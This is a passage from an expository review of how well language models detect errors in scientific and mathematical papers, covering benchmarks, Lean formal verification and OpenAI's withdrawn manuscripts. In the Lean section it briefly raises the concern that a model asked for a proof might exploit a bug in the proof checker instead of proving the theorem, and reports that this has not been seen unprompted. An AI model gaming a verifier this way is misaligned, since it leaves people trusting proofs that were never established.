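| Quarterly company filings | 63,000 | 73% | 84% |
| Non-fiction books | 109,000 | 52% | 63% |
| Municipal bond disclosures | 123,000 | 43% | 60% |
| **All** | **63,000** | **64%** | **76%** |

Longer documents were generally harder. gpt-5 did worse on structural inconsistencies (54%) than on numerical ones (68%) or conceptual and logical ones (70%). Planted inconsistencies may be easier to find than natural ones. Lovering and colleagues collected 45 financial reports in which analysts had found real inconsistencies, mostly in long tables, and the best models found only about one in ten of them.

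In a separate experiment, gpt-5 read 50 computational linguistics papers from the preprint server arXiv, with no planted inconsistencies. It made 196 suggestions, and two members of the research team judged 136 of them, nearly three per paper, to be real inconsistencies that the papers' authors had missed. The two graders agreed on only 68% of the suggestions before they discussed them. For 25 of the papers, the team also knew of an inconsistency that the authors had corrected in a later version, and gpt-5 found 12 of those 25.

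None of the inconsistencies that gpt-5 found in these papers changed a conclusion, although some made the results look better than they were. An inconsistency means that at least one of two statements is wrong, but it affects a conclusion only if the conclusion relies on the wrong statement and the corrected statement would support a different one. For example, if a table in the drug trial listed 37 improved patients and the text listed 36, either 62% or 60% of the patients who finished the trial on the drug would have improved. The argument about the dropouts would be the same in both cases.

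Lovering and colleagues' paper seems to contain an inconsistency too. It counts 136 of 196 suggested inconsistencies as real, which is 69.4%, but a table gives the share as 72.1% for one half of the 50 papers and 70.1% for the other. Any weighted average of those two figures would be above 70%. Whichever count is right, about seven in ten suggestions were real, which is enough for the paper's argument.

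### Questions about what an experiment shows

A checker also has to understand why a result came out as it did. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RPC-Bench* by turning peer reviewers' comments on computer science papers, and the authors' replies, into questions with reference answers. The test set has 2,787 questions about 200 papers.

About a quarter of the benchmark consists of claims that a model has to mark as true or false. One concerns whether Eureka, a system that writes reward functions (the scoring rules used to train robots and other agents), produces significantly better functions than human-designed ones. Chen and colleagues found that models had limited accuracy on these claims, and suggest that they may fail to pick out the crucial evidence in a long text. Some models that read the pages as images did relatively well. Some wrong answers were unrelated to evidence.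 For example, Claude Sonnet 4 answered the question about Eureka with "FalseTrue", which was marked wrong.

Another 14% of the questions are about experimental analysis, which covers why a result occurred, how it relates to the proposed method and how far it generalizes. Models did worse on these than on questions about what a concept means, and the gap was larger when they read page images. Across all the open-ended questions, GPT-5 scored highest, with 68.2 out of 100 for correctness and completeness combined. GPT-5.2 scored 65.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64.6 and Gemini 3 Pro 61.5. GPT-5's lead calls for some caution because GPT-5 was also one of the two graders, which were the models that had agreed best with human judges.

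GPT-5's score fell to 57.1 when it was given page images instead of text. One question was about what happens when a weight threshold described in a paper is left out. With the text, GPT-5 named three tasks with worse results and gave the figures, but with images it answered that the paper reports no such mechanism. The images covered only the first 15 pages of each paper, so the relevant passage may have been missing, and the setup may account for some of the apparent weakness with images.

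RPC-Bench is also limited as a test of checkers because its reference answers come from the papers' authors. If a reviewer doubted a result and the authors defended it, a model has to reproduce that defense to score well. A high score shows that a model understands the authors' reasoning, which a checker needs to do, but the model gets no credit for recognizing when that reasoning is bad.

### Linking claims to evidence

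To judge a whole paper, a checker first has to list its claims and match each with its evidence. *Can AI Validate Science?* (Javaji, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on this task, using 100 recent AI papers in which researchers had marked the claims and supporting passages. The best F1 score was 0.59 for claims and 0.47 for evidence. Authors usually announce their claims, but evidence is scattered and looks much like the text around it. When the models handled one claim at a time, they found more of the evidence but also proposed many more links, some spanning more than 2,000 sentences.

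People don't fully agree on this task either. When other annotators re-marked 30 of the papers, agreement between annotators, also measured by F1, was 0.76 for claims and 0.66 for evidence. A model is unlikely to score much higher than that against one person's markings. The models tested, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

In *SciVer*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) removed most of the searching by giving models each claim with a short extract from a computer science paper. The extracts averaged about 570 words, with one or two tables or charts, and the models had to judge whether the claim followed. The 3,000 claims are of four types, based on how the evidence has to be combined. The table compares o4-mini, the best of 21 models, with two experts who each judged 40 claims. Guessing would give 50%.

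| What the claim requires | o4-mini | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Reading one piece of information | 85.0% | 100% |
| Combining separate pieces | 80.6% | 95% |
| A chain in which each step uses the one before | 77.6% | 90% |
| Evidence plus knowledge of the field | 67.6% | 90% |
| **All** | **77.7%** | **93.8%** |

The model was worse at combining evidence than at reading it directly from the text, even when the input was short and contained the right material. However, Wang and colleagues made their false claims by altering true ones, and the altered wording can reveal that a claim is false.

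*Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that avoided this problem. The organizers kept each claim in its original wording and altered the evidence, for example by changing one cell of a table or swapping two labels in a figure's legend. The dataset has 1,633 such cases from 180 papers in machine learning, language processing and medicine. A system scored a point in the main ranking only if it accepted the claim with the original evidence and rejected it with the altered evidence.

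The two best systems, one of which used some human review, scored 98.1%, but they compared the two versions of the evidence knowing that only one could support the claim. Readers of a real paper can't do this because they don't have a second, altered copy of its tables. The best system that judged each case separately scored 73.8%. It was right in 86.5% of individual cases, so its score is close to the 75% expected for getting two independent cases right. *SciClaimEval* (2026), an earlier paper on the dataset, found that models had more trouble with figures than with tables. The organizers had also removed claims with subjective wording such as "large margin", which excluded many of the overstatements that a checker would meet in practice.

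All of these tests give the model either the claim or the evidence, or at least tell it to look for a particular relation between them. Zhang and colleagues instead asked six models for an ordinary review of 31 complete manuscripts in which peer reviewers had found a conflict between a figure or table and the text. Of 1,445 reviews, 60.6% mentioned the flawed figure or table, but only 3.3% identified the conflict. The reviews mentioned a neighboring figure with no known flaw almost as often as the flawed one, so a comment on a figure is poor evidence that the model compared it with the text.

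In a second run with 186 reviews for each version of the request, 4.3% of ordinary reviews identified the conflict. Asking the models to check for contradictions raised this to 7.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Naming the figure that contained the conflict, without saying that anything was wrong with it, raised the rate to 20.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 16.1% to 45.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro from 9.7% to 35.5% and GPT-5.4 from zero to 19.4%. Telling the models where to look helped a great deal, but they still missed the conflict in most reviews. Many reviews criticized the right part of the figure for the wrong reason.

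The true rates are probably lower. Language models did the grading, and when two of the researchers checked a sample from the first run, both confirmed only 10 of the 19 diagnoses that the graders had accepted and the researchers could judge. The tested models were not the newest, and the team used some of their successors, including Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5, as graders.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to have the models supply the missing hint themselves. Each model ranked the figures and tables by how central they were to the paper's claims, then checked the top three against the text. The models found the conflict in 4.8% of runs, hardly more than in an ordinary review. The flawed figure was among the top three only about a third of the time, because a figure central to the argument doesn't necessarily disagree with the text. Ranking figures by how likely they are to conflict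 with the text might work better, but the team did not test this.

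## Checking a proof that runs through a whole paper

The models in that last test had to compare a figure with a few sentences of text. In a mathematics paper, the proof of the main theorem may start from a definition on page 2 and rely on dozens of intermediate results, and a mistake in any of them can leave the theorem unproved. A checker has to work out which results the theorem depends on and then check each one.

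### What a theorem depends on

A theorem depends on definitions, which fix what its terms mean, and on hypotheses, the conditions under which the authors say it holds. Its proof usually uses lemmas from the same paper and results cited from other papers. Each cited result has its own hypotheses, and the authors must show that their case meets them.

An invented paper about divisibility by 11 is short enough to follow completely. Its authors use a well-known shortcut. They give the last digit of a number a plus sign, change the sign at each step to the left, and add up the signed digits. For 3773 the sum is −3 + 7 − 7 + 3 = 0. When the sum is zero, 11 divides the number, and 3773 is indeed 11 × 343. The shortcut works because 1,001, 99 and 11 are all multiples of 11, so a number with the digits a, b, c and d is a multiple of 11 plus its signed sum:

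1000a + 100b + 10c + d = (1001a + 99b + 11c) + (−a + b − c + d)

Here is the whole paper:

| Item | What it states | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Definition 1 | The last digit has the sign +1, and each step to the left multiplies the sign by −1 | |
| Cited result | If the signed digits of a number add up to zero, 11 divides the number | Definition 1 |
| Lemma 2 | Two steps to the left multiply the sign by −1 | Definition 1 |
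| Lemma 3 | The signed digits of a number of the form abab add up to zero | Lemma 2 |
| Theorem 4 | 11 divides every number of the form abab, such as 1212 | Lemma 3, cited result |
| Corollary 5 | 11 divides every number with four equal digits, such as 4444 | Theorem 4 |
| Theorem 6 | 11 divides every number of the form abba, such as 3773 | Definition 1, cited result |

Lemma 2 has the wrong sign. Moving two places to the left changes the sign twice, so digits two places apart have the same sign.

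Everything after Lemma 2 is correct in form. To prove Lemma 3, the authors note that the two a's in abab are two places apart, so by Lemma 2 they have opposite signs and cancel, and so do the two b's. To prove Theorem 4, they take the zero from Lemma 3 and apply the cited result. Anyone who accepts Lemma 2 has to accept Theorem 4 as well. But with the right sign, the sum for abab is

−a + b − a + b = 2(b − a)

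which is zero only when the two digits are equal. For all other numbers of this form, the cited result doesn't apply, and the theorem is unproved.

Theorem 4 is also false, because 1212 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 11. Corollary 5 is true (4444 is 11 × 404), although its proof depends on the same wrong lemma. A correct proof would cancel neighboring digits instead. The mistake doesn't affect Theorem 6. The a's in abba are three places apart and the b's are next to each other, so both pairs have opposite signs by Definition 1 alone.

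A checker that reads only Theorem 4 and its proof will find no mistake, because the proof is valid as long as Lemma 3 is true. To find the wrong sign, the checker has to go back through Lemma 3 to Lemma 2. It then has to work forward to see that the error invalidates the proofs of Theorem 4 and Corollary 5 but not the proof of Theorem 6.

Research papers contain far more steps than this, and a checker can also object to sound steps. If it wrongly objected to one sound step in 100, at random, a correct proof with 200 steps would pass without objection only 13% of the time.

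### False steps, gaps and missing hypotheses

Lemma 2 is a *false step*, a statement or inference in the proof that is wrong. A proof can also have a *gap*, where the authors give no adequate reason for a step that may well be true. Suppose they add after Theorem 6, without proof, that 11 also divides longer palindromes with an even number of digits. The claim is true, but the reader has to supply the short argument for it. Matching digits in such a palindrome are always an odd number of places apart, so they have opposite signs and cancel.

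If the authors instead write that 11 divides every palindrome, they have left out a hypothesis. The palindrome 131 is a counterexample, since dividing it by 11 leaves a remainder of 10. Adding "with an even number of digits" makes the statement true and probably gives the authors the result they wanted.

A *false theorem* is one that no such small addition can fix. A theorem with a missing hypothesis is also false, strictly speaking, but more of it remains true after the correction. Theorem 4 holds only for numbers with four equal digits, and that case is Corollary 5.

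A checker needs different evidence for each of these. It can show that a step is false by pointing to it and redoing the calculation. Before it reports a gap, or any other omission, it has to read the whole paper. A *counterexample*, a case that meets the hypotheses but not the conclusion, is enough to refute a theorem. Someone who has never looked at Lemma 2 can refute Theorem 4 with the number 1212, but can't tell from it where the proof went wrong or which other results have the same problem.

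### The OpenAI withdrawals of October 2026

A single sign error undermined three mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in 2026. On October 6, the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It warned in the accompanying notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that some results without a computer-checked proof "could have issues". It withdrew the three manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

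网易's *刚刚，OpenAI撤回了三篇AI数学论文，竟是因为符号写错了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal NetEase, describes OpenAI's notes in more detail. All three manuscripts were about the Hodge conjecture, a problem about geometric spaces defined by polynomial equations. The faulty one dealt with a class of eight-dimensional spaces. In a key argument, the model had recorded the sign of a geometric operation as +1, but by the manuscript's own convention it should have been −1. The manuscript relied on a classical theorem that requires a certain count to be zero. With the correct sign, terms that were supposed to cancel no longer did, and the count was not zero. As with Theorem 4, the cited theorem was correct but no longer applied.

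The other two manuscripts, on spaces called K3 surfaces, used the same construction, so OpenAI withdrew their proofs too. It stressed in all three notices that the statements might still be true. It kept the main result from the same group of manuscripts, a proof of one version of the Hodge conjecture for a different class of spaces, and changed only the references in that paper.

According to the same article, OpenAI did not say who found the error, so we don't know whether it was a model or a mathematician. The case shows how far the effects of one wrong sign can spread, but it isn't evidence for or against language models as checkers. The faulty manuscript was dated September 18, so whatever checks OpenAI made in the 18 days before the release missed the error.

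OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements and clearer hypotheses, which covers most of the faults described above. One of the revised manuscripts claims to prove a conjecture by the mathematician Simon Donaldson. Its main result did not change, but a stronger side result, also produced by the model, turned out to be false in general. OpenAI narrowed the side result to a special case and added a counterexample to the general version.

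Together, the withdrawals and revisions affected 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. That percentage is not an estimate of how many contain errors, because a day is far too short to check them all. Retraction Watch quotes Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, who was not surprised that one error had spread to three manuscripts and suspected that people would find more.

### What a Lean check certifies

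None of the three withdrawn manuscripts came with a proof in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. The writer, who may be a person or a model, translates the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof into Lean, a process called formalization. Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, describes the central idea as a small trusted program, the kernel, that checks proofs that don't have to be trusted. The kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules, whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable model wrote it.

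Lean's kernel would have rejected the invented paper at Lemma 2, because no valid proof can show that two sign changes amount to one. But Lean also lets users add axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. If someone added Lemma 2 as an axiom, the rest of the paper would pass, including the false theorem.

For this reason, the existence of Lean code isn't enough. Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, lists three things to check: that the proofs pass the kernel, that they contain no cheats such as extra axioms, and that the formal statements mean the same as the informal ones in the paper. A computer can do the first two checks, but the third requires someone to compare the formal statements with the paper.

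Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives an example of how this comparison can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A two-line Lean version looks right but is false, because it covers all "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

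Anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover this mistake. A formal statement that is true but weaker than the paper's claim is more likely to mislead people. For example, someone could attach a correct Lean proof of Corollary 5 to the invented paper, whose main claim is Theorem 4. The kernel would accept the proof, and a reader who knew only that the paper "has a Lean proof" would believe Theorem 4, which is false.

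Lean code that doesn't cover the main theorem is common in OpenAI's release. About 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, around 38 (13%) had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4, and OpenAI never claimed otherwise. The post suggests that OpenAI released the manuscripts before some of the formalizations were complete.

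OpenAI's own count was higher. 网易 reports that after the first update, OpenAI said 300 of the remaining 719 manuscripts (42%) had a formalized main result. If 38 of 290 theorems lack a formalized main result, only about 252 have one. The two counts may use different units or different versions of the collection, but either way, a reader who wants to rely on a particular theorem has to look at its code.

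Checking that a formal statement means what it should can be a lot of work. Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains many standard definitions that experts have checked, but it doesn't yet cover all of mathematics. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needs over 10,000 lines of code in addition to Mathlib, not counting any proof. The company Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's meaning depends on definitions that take up about 5,600 lines of Axiom's code, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the relevant ones. In the author's view, the best evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that it managed to prove it. This makes sense, since defining one of the groups incorrectly would probably have made the list incomplete and the theorem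 false.

Even running the check can be difficult. Anthropic formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of code, and the author's computer ran out of memory trying to compile it. Anthropic had to provide access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The kernel can also have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a brief rise in the number of bugs found in Lean's kernel and similar programs in 2026, after AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that a model asked for a proof might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, but Breitner has not seen a model do this without being told to. The usual precaution is to run the same proof through several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote a checker that has itself been formally verified, and mathematicians used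 it in November 2026 to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. With these precautions, a mismatch between the formal statement and the paper seems more likely than a false proof that gets past the kernel.

A Lean proof also doesn't establish that the proof printed in the paper is correct. It may reach the same theorem by a different route, or fix a step that remains wrong in the printed version. This matters to someone who wants to reuse the printed argument for another problem, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

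Language models now do much of the translation. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results. A checker could work the same way, with a model writing the Lean code and the kernel rejecting any proof that contains a mistake. But someone would still have to compare the theorem in the code with the one in the paper, and a language model doing this can overlook a condition or misread a definition, as it can in any other paper. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of papers that AI has formalized, warns users that this comparison requires human verification. A failed attempt is also hard to interpret, because the paper may be wrong, the library may lack the necessary definitions, or the model may not be good enough.

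### Checking proofs without Lean

Most papers have no Lean proof. Castillo-Ramirez (2026) argues in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* that formalizing every paper would be slow and expensive, and that a search for mistakes is often enough. He used AI to check a few dozen published papers in his own areas of research. It flagged a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed all five himself.

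One of the papers was his own, published in 2023 in the journal *Semigroup Forum*. He had wondered for some time about a subtle calculation in its last section. According to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, the proof of Theorem 17 described certain functions incorrectly, but the theorem still seemed to hold with the right description. His co-author had pointed out the same problem a few months earlier, which is independent evidence that the mistake was real. In some of the other papers, the AI found counterexamples to the theorems themselves.

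Castillo-Ramirez thinks the main advantage of such a report is that a person can check it quickly. If a checker shows why a lemma fails for n = 2, a mathematician can confirm it in minutes, whereas checking every proof in the paper could take weeks. Dividing 1212 by 11 is the same kind of check. A report that a step "needs more justification" takes longer to assess, because the justification may be somewhere else.

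Five correct flags out of five is a good result, but we can't infer much from it about precision in general. Even if the five were a random sample of the AI's flags, the 95% confidence interval for its precision would extend down to 48%. They weren't random, since he chose papers in fields he knew, including one he already had doubts about. People who try the same check and get mostly false alarms may also be less likely to write about it.

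We can learn even less about recall from the experiment, because Castillo-Ramirez doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed. The five it found could be all the mistakes in the papers or a tenth of them. His account does show that a 2026 model can find real, previously unpublished mistakes in research mathematics, and that at least one mathematician found the reports worth reading.

Two older models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did much worse on a mathematics paper with a known gap. The paper, by Petersen and Tommasi, is about configuration spaces and is included in SPOT. They had withdrawn it because the gap was in the core arguments for two theorems and invalidated most of the paper. Son and colleagues had an expert look at what the models reported. Both models criticized only Section 3, the one part that the gap did not affect.

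The criticisms were also wrong. According to o3, one term in a formula known as the Eichler–Shimura isomorphism should not depend on a certain number, but the formula in the paper was correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged a theorem as contradicting the paper's own derivation. Its calculations were reasonable, but they relied on a false claim, and Son and colleagues compare this to a student who misremembers something.

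They suggest that o3 went wrong because the formula rarely appears on the internet in this kind of context and may look different in more common sources. Recognizing that the versions are equivalent takes a real understanding of several subjects. The invented paper has a simple version of this problem. If it had given the plus sign to the first digit instead of the last, the signed sum for abab would be 2(a − b) instead of 2(b − a). Each is correct under its own definition. A checker that remembers one version and reads the other may report a sign error that isn't there. But if it assumes that every unfamiliar sign is a matter of convention, it will miss the error in OpenAI's manuscript. To avoid both mistakes, the checker has to work out the sign from the definition in the paper it is reading.

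The Petersen and Tommasi case also shows why a test should require models to say where the error is. If the two models had been asked only whether the paper was sound, they would have been marked correct for answering "no", even though their objections were false. A reader who checked those objections and rejected them might then have trusted the paper more than before.

This result comes from one paper and two models from spring 2025, and it is not typical of o3's performance on mathematics. With four attempts per paper, o3 found 62.6% of SPOT's equation and proof errors. The newer pseudo-formalization methods still missed about 40% of the known errors in mathematics papers after eight runs. This is compatible with Castillo-Ramirez's results, which provide little evidence about recall.

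When a checker misses 40% of errors, a report of no errors is hard to interpret. Suppose 10 of 100 mathematics papers have one serious error each, and a checker finds 60% of these errors and never raises a false alarm. It flags six papers. Of the other 94, four contain a serious error, so the risk for a paper that passes falls from 10% to about 4%. This would help a journal editor decide which papers need the closest reading. For a mathematician who wants to build years of work on one theorem, 4% may be too high, and a Lean proof of the right statement may be worth the effort.

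## Errors that overturn a conclusion and errors on the surface

The estimate for those 100 mathematics papers included only serious errors. In practice, checkers report errors of every kind, and may list a wrong page reference next to a false theorem. A reader who wants to know whether the paper's conclusion still holds has to sort the errors by how much they affect it.

### Correct the error, then look again

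An *invalidating error* is one whose correction leaves the paper's conclusion without support. Correcting a *surface fault* doesn't change what the paper supports. You can tell them apart by correcting the error, following the correction through everything that depends on it, and checking whether the paper still supports the conclusion as worded. A conclusion that loses its support may still be true. For example, Corollary 5 in the paper on divisibility is true, but correcting the sign in Lemma 2 removes its only proof.

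Gemini 2.5 Pro found a clear surface error in the paper on porous materials, the one with the two acid concentrations. The paper gives the surface area of one material as 1,606 cm² per gram, but the unit should be m², so the printed value is 10,000 times too small. Gemini called this a fundamental data-reporting mistake, but correcting the unit brings the value in line with those of the related materials and changes nothing else in the paper.

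Even this correction takes some judgment. If the number and unit were both right, the material would have almost no pores, which would be a serious problem in a paper about porous materials. Son and colleagues judged it a typo because the paper never mentions such an extreme property. It was the only real error they saw a model find that was missing from their answer key.

An error that does no harm in one paper can overturn the conclusion of another. Suppose that in a drug trial 30 of 60 patients improved on the drug and 36 of 90 on the placebo, a gap of 10 percentage points. The authors print the formula for the standard error, which measures how much a result varies by chance, without its square root sign. If their software used the correct formula, the 95% confidence interval runs from −6 to 26 points. They report that the trial is inconclusive, and the misprint doesn't affect that conclusion.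 If they used the formula as printed, the interval runs from about 9 to 11 points, and they conclude that the drug works. Restoring the root sign overturns that conclusion. A checker can tell the two cases apart by recalculating the interval from the patient counts.

Several errors can also be fatal only in combination. Take the finishers in the original trial, and suppose that the authors miscounted two patients in each group:

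| Correction | Improved on the drug | Improved on placebo | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 of 60 | 36 of 90 | 0.016 |
| Drug group only | 34 of 60 | 36 of 90 | 0.045 |
| Placebo group only | 36 of 60 | 38 of 90 | 0.033 |
| Both groups | 34 of 60 | 38 of 90 | 0.083 |

Correcting either miscount alone leaves the result significant at the usual 5% threshold, but correcting both does not. A checker that tested each miscount separately would classify both as surface errors. Errors can also cancel out, as two wrong signs in a calculation do, so correcting only one would make a sound result look wrong. It is safer to correct all the known errors first and then put them back one at a time to see which ones matter.

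Whether an error in a proof is on the surface depends on how much repair counts as a correction. One paper examined in *To Err Is Human*, the study of published AI papers, contains a proof that a way of measuring the size of a matrix obeys the standard rules, including that the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes. The proof has "equal to" where it needs "at most", and it omits an absolute value sign. Correcting those symbols makes the proof work, so the errors are surface faults under this test, although the study counts them as substantive.

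Another paper in the study has a false theorem, which no correction to the proof can save. The theorem says that a type of neural network always gives different outputs for different graphs if each of its component functions gives different outputs for different inputs. A human reviewer built a counterexample from two graphs, each with two unconnected nodes. The nodes have the numbers 0 and 2 in one graph and 1 and 3 in the other. The network's one layer swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, and its last step pools the old and new numbers without recording which node they came from. Both graphs produce the collection 0, 1, 2, 3, so the network gives the same output for both.

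Some errors fall between these two cases because the authors can repair them, but only with new work. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* quotes an author who tried Google's system before submitting a paper. The author called the bug it found "embarrassingly simple", but fixing it meant changing and adding seven or eight pages of technical content. The revised paper may well support its conclusion, but the original didn't. Correcting an error should therefore mean replacing what is wrong and recalculating what follows, not supplying a new argument.

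Whether an error overturns a conclusion also depends on the conclusion's wording. One SPOT paper argues, against established climate science, that human emissions of carbon dioxide hardly matter. It uses a standard formula for the warming effect of the gas, 5.35 × ln(C/C₀), but takes the logarithm to base 10 instead of the natural logarithm, which makes the effect too small by a factor of 2.3. For a doubling of carbon dioxide, the paper reports a warming of 0.64 to 0.81 °C, but the correct logarithm gives 1.5 to 1.9 °C.

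o3 found the slip and said that it invalidated the claim that future warming is negligible. Son and colleagues considered this overstated, because the corrected warming is still modest and does not overturn the paper's broader argument. Both can be right. The error is fatal to "negligible", since few people would use that word for 1.9 °C, but not to a vaguer claim of limited warming.

### Why invalidating errors might be harder to find

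Surface faults are plausibly easier for checkers to find. A misspelled word or an impossible percentage looks wrong on its own, whereas every sentence around an invalidating error can read well. In the drug trial, every reported number is correct, and a reader can notice the problem only by comparing distant passages or knowing that dropouts can bias a trial. The reader then has to work out what depends on the faulty step.

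Each part of this argument has exceptions. The sign error that invalidated three of OpenAI's manuscripts was a single wrong symbol, and the missing square root is visible in one line. Some surface errors, such as slightly different sample sizes in two tables, also require comparing distant pages. So the argument describes a tendency at best, and experiments are needed to measure how strong it is.

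### SPOT

SPOT was an early attempt to measure how well models find errors that matter. Son and colleagues started from 14,000 withdrawn papers on arXiv and from PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published papers. They used GPT-4o to discard comments that did not point to a specific place or that required outside evidence, then kept only papers from 2024 onward, which left 273 candidates. They kept only errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged, and human annotators checked that each one was visible in the paper. This left 91 errors in 83 papers. The papers' authors had published corrections for 59 of the errors and retracted the paper over the other 32.

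The team used these responses as a rough measure of severity. This measure differs from the test above because authors may correct an error that affects no conclusion. In the paper on porous materials, for example, the known errors were mostly mislabeled samples, and none affected the conclusions. SPOT therefore contains both invalidating errors and surface faults.

A model got credit only if it gave the right location and a second model confirmed that it had described the same error as the answer key. In spring 2025, o3 did best, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%, meaning that about 15 of its reports didn't match the answer key for every one that did. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a recall of 10.1%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 both had 6.0%.

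The models also rarely found the same error again when they reread a paper. The team ran each model eight times and estimated its confidence in an error from the number of runs that found it. Among 498 pairings of a model with a paper, only two, both with o3, reached full confidence. However, o3 must have found some errors repeatedly and had little chance of finding others, because four runs together found only 37.8% of the errors. If every error had the same 18.4% chance of being found in each run, four runs would have found about 56%.

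The results differed more by type of material than one would expect if an error's severity were the main obstacle to finding it. The table shows the share of errors each model found in at least one of four runs.

| Type of error | Errors | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations and proofs | 37 | 67.5% | 38.4% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Duplicated figures | 27 | 0% | 5.5% | 34.9% | 41.1% |
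| Conflicting data | 18 | 25.7% | 36.5% | 29.3% | 19.2% |
| Statistical reporting | 4 | 88.4% | 57.7% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Wrong or mislabeled materials | 3 | 62.7% | 0% | 16.8% | 16.5% |
| Experimental setup | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These numbers come from the detailed results, and the main text gives slightly different ones in places, including 62.6% for o3 on equations and proofs. Either way, o3 found most of the mathematical errors and none of the duplicated figures. Most of the retractions were over equations and proofs, so o3 did well on the type with the most severe errors. GPT-4.1, though weaker overall, found over 40% of the duplicated figures but almost none of the mathematical errors.

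We can't conclude from this that severe errors are easy to detect. A fair comparison would hold the material constant, for instance by comparing proofs that led to a retraction with proofs that needed only a correction. The published results are instead broken down by error type and by field, and they show that a model's average score on a mixed collection is a poor predictor of how well it will detect the errors in a particular paper.

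Figures also affected how well models found errors that a reader can find without them. The team reran the models on 48 such errors with all images removed. GPT-4.1's recall rose from 0.5% to 8.4%, so the images had apparently distracted it. Recall fell from 34.6% to 25.7% for o3 and from 13.7% to 6.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that these two had used the figures to understand the paper.

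Newer systems do much better on part of SPOT. Google's Paper Assistant Tool found 89.7% of 29 proof errors in mathematics and computer science papers, though with a more lenient grader.

### Passages that read well by themselves

An error can be hard to see in text that looks sound, as in one SPOT paper on hypersurfaces, which are shapes defined by a single polynomial equation. Its authors withdrew it, noting that they had accidentally included an assumption in the setup of Section 2.2, so Theorem 2.3 holds only under an extra condition. After Son and colleagues cleaned up the extracted text, o3 reported no errors in the paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged Theorem 2.3, but for a different problem, which the expert did not consider an error.

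Google's team saw something similar with a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a single call, the model accepted a false claim about certain maps in a paper on Banach spaces (a type of infinite-dimensional space). The full Paper Assistant Tool, which divides a paper into segments and spends more computation on the difficult ones, constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem. Both checked the same passage, so the difference came from how thoroughly they tested it.

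Omissions are the extreme case because they leave no wrong sentence to notice. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* combined the results of eleven system configurations on its 100 planted errors. Seven errors were missed by every configuration, and all seven were deletions. In one paper, the deleted text included the statement that the authors had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without that statement, a careful reader should ask whether they tried several outcomes and reported only the favorable ones, but no system flagged this possibility.

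These cases support the idea that errors are harder to find when nothing on the page looks wrong. They don't show that this difficulty is limited to errors that overturn a conclusion, because a surface error can also be an omission, such as a missing page number.

### Distance and expert knowledge

Son and colleagues tested whether models find errors more easily when given only the page with the error instead of the whole paper. They used 36 errors, leaving out proofs and anything that spanned several sections, so the experiment did not test conflicts between distant pages. Gemini 2.5 Pro's recall rose by 13.5 percentage points and o3's by 8.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick gained about 2 points each, and an open Qwen model did not improve. So at least some models miss errors in a full paper that they can find when given the single page.

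Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, compared local errors with ones that require more context, and their result goes against the argument that the latter are harder to find. They planted errors in papers from eight fields and tested OpenAIReview, a system that reads a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of its definitions, equations and claims. With GPT-5.5, it found 85% of the errors in experimental design or analysis, 83% of the false claims and 70% of the reasoning errors, but only 47% of the local changes to mathematics, such as a flipped sign or an altered index.

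The running summary seems to help the system find errors that need context. When GPT-5.5 read the whole paper with a single prompt, it found 67% of the experimental errors, 67% of the false claims and 60% of the reasoning errors, and the system improved on all three. The summary made almost no difference for local changes to mathematics (46% against 47%). The errors that need context were not the hardest to find.

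Nguyen and colleagues call the local changes "surface" errors, but many would not count as surface errors under the test above. The team removed changes that looked like typos, for example because no later step used the altered value, so a wrong sign that survived this filter could well overturn the conclusion. When they inspected 40 planted errors by hand, they found that 7 were ambiguous or not errors, and these were concentrated among numerical changes and empirical claims. Such cases may have lowered the score for local mathematics somewhat.

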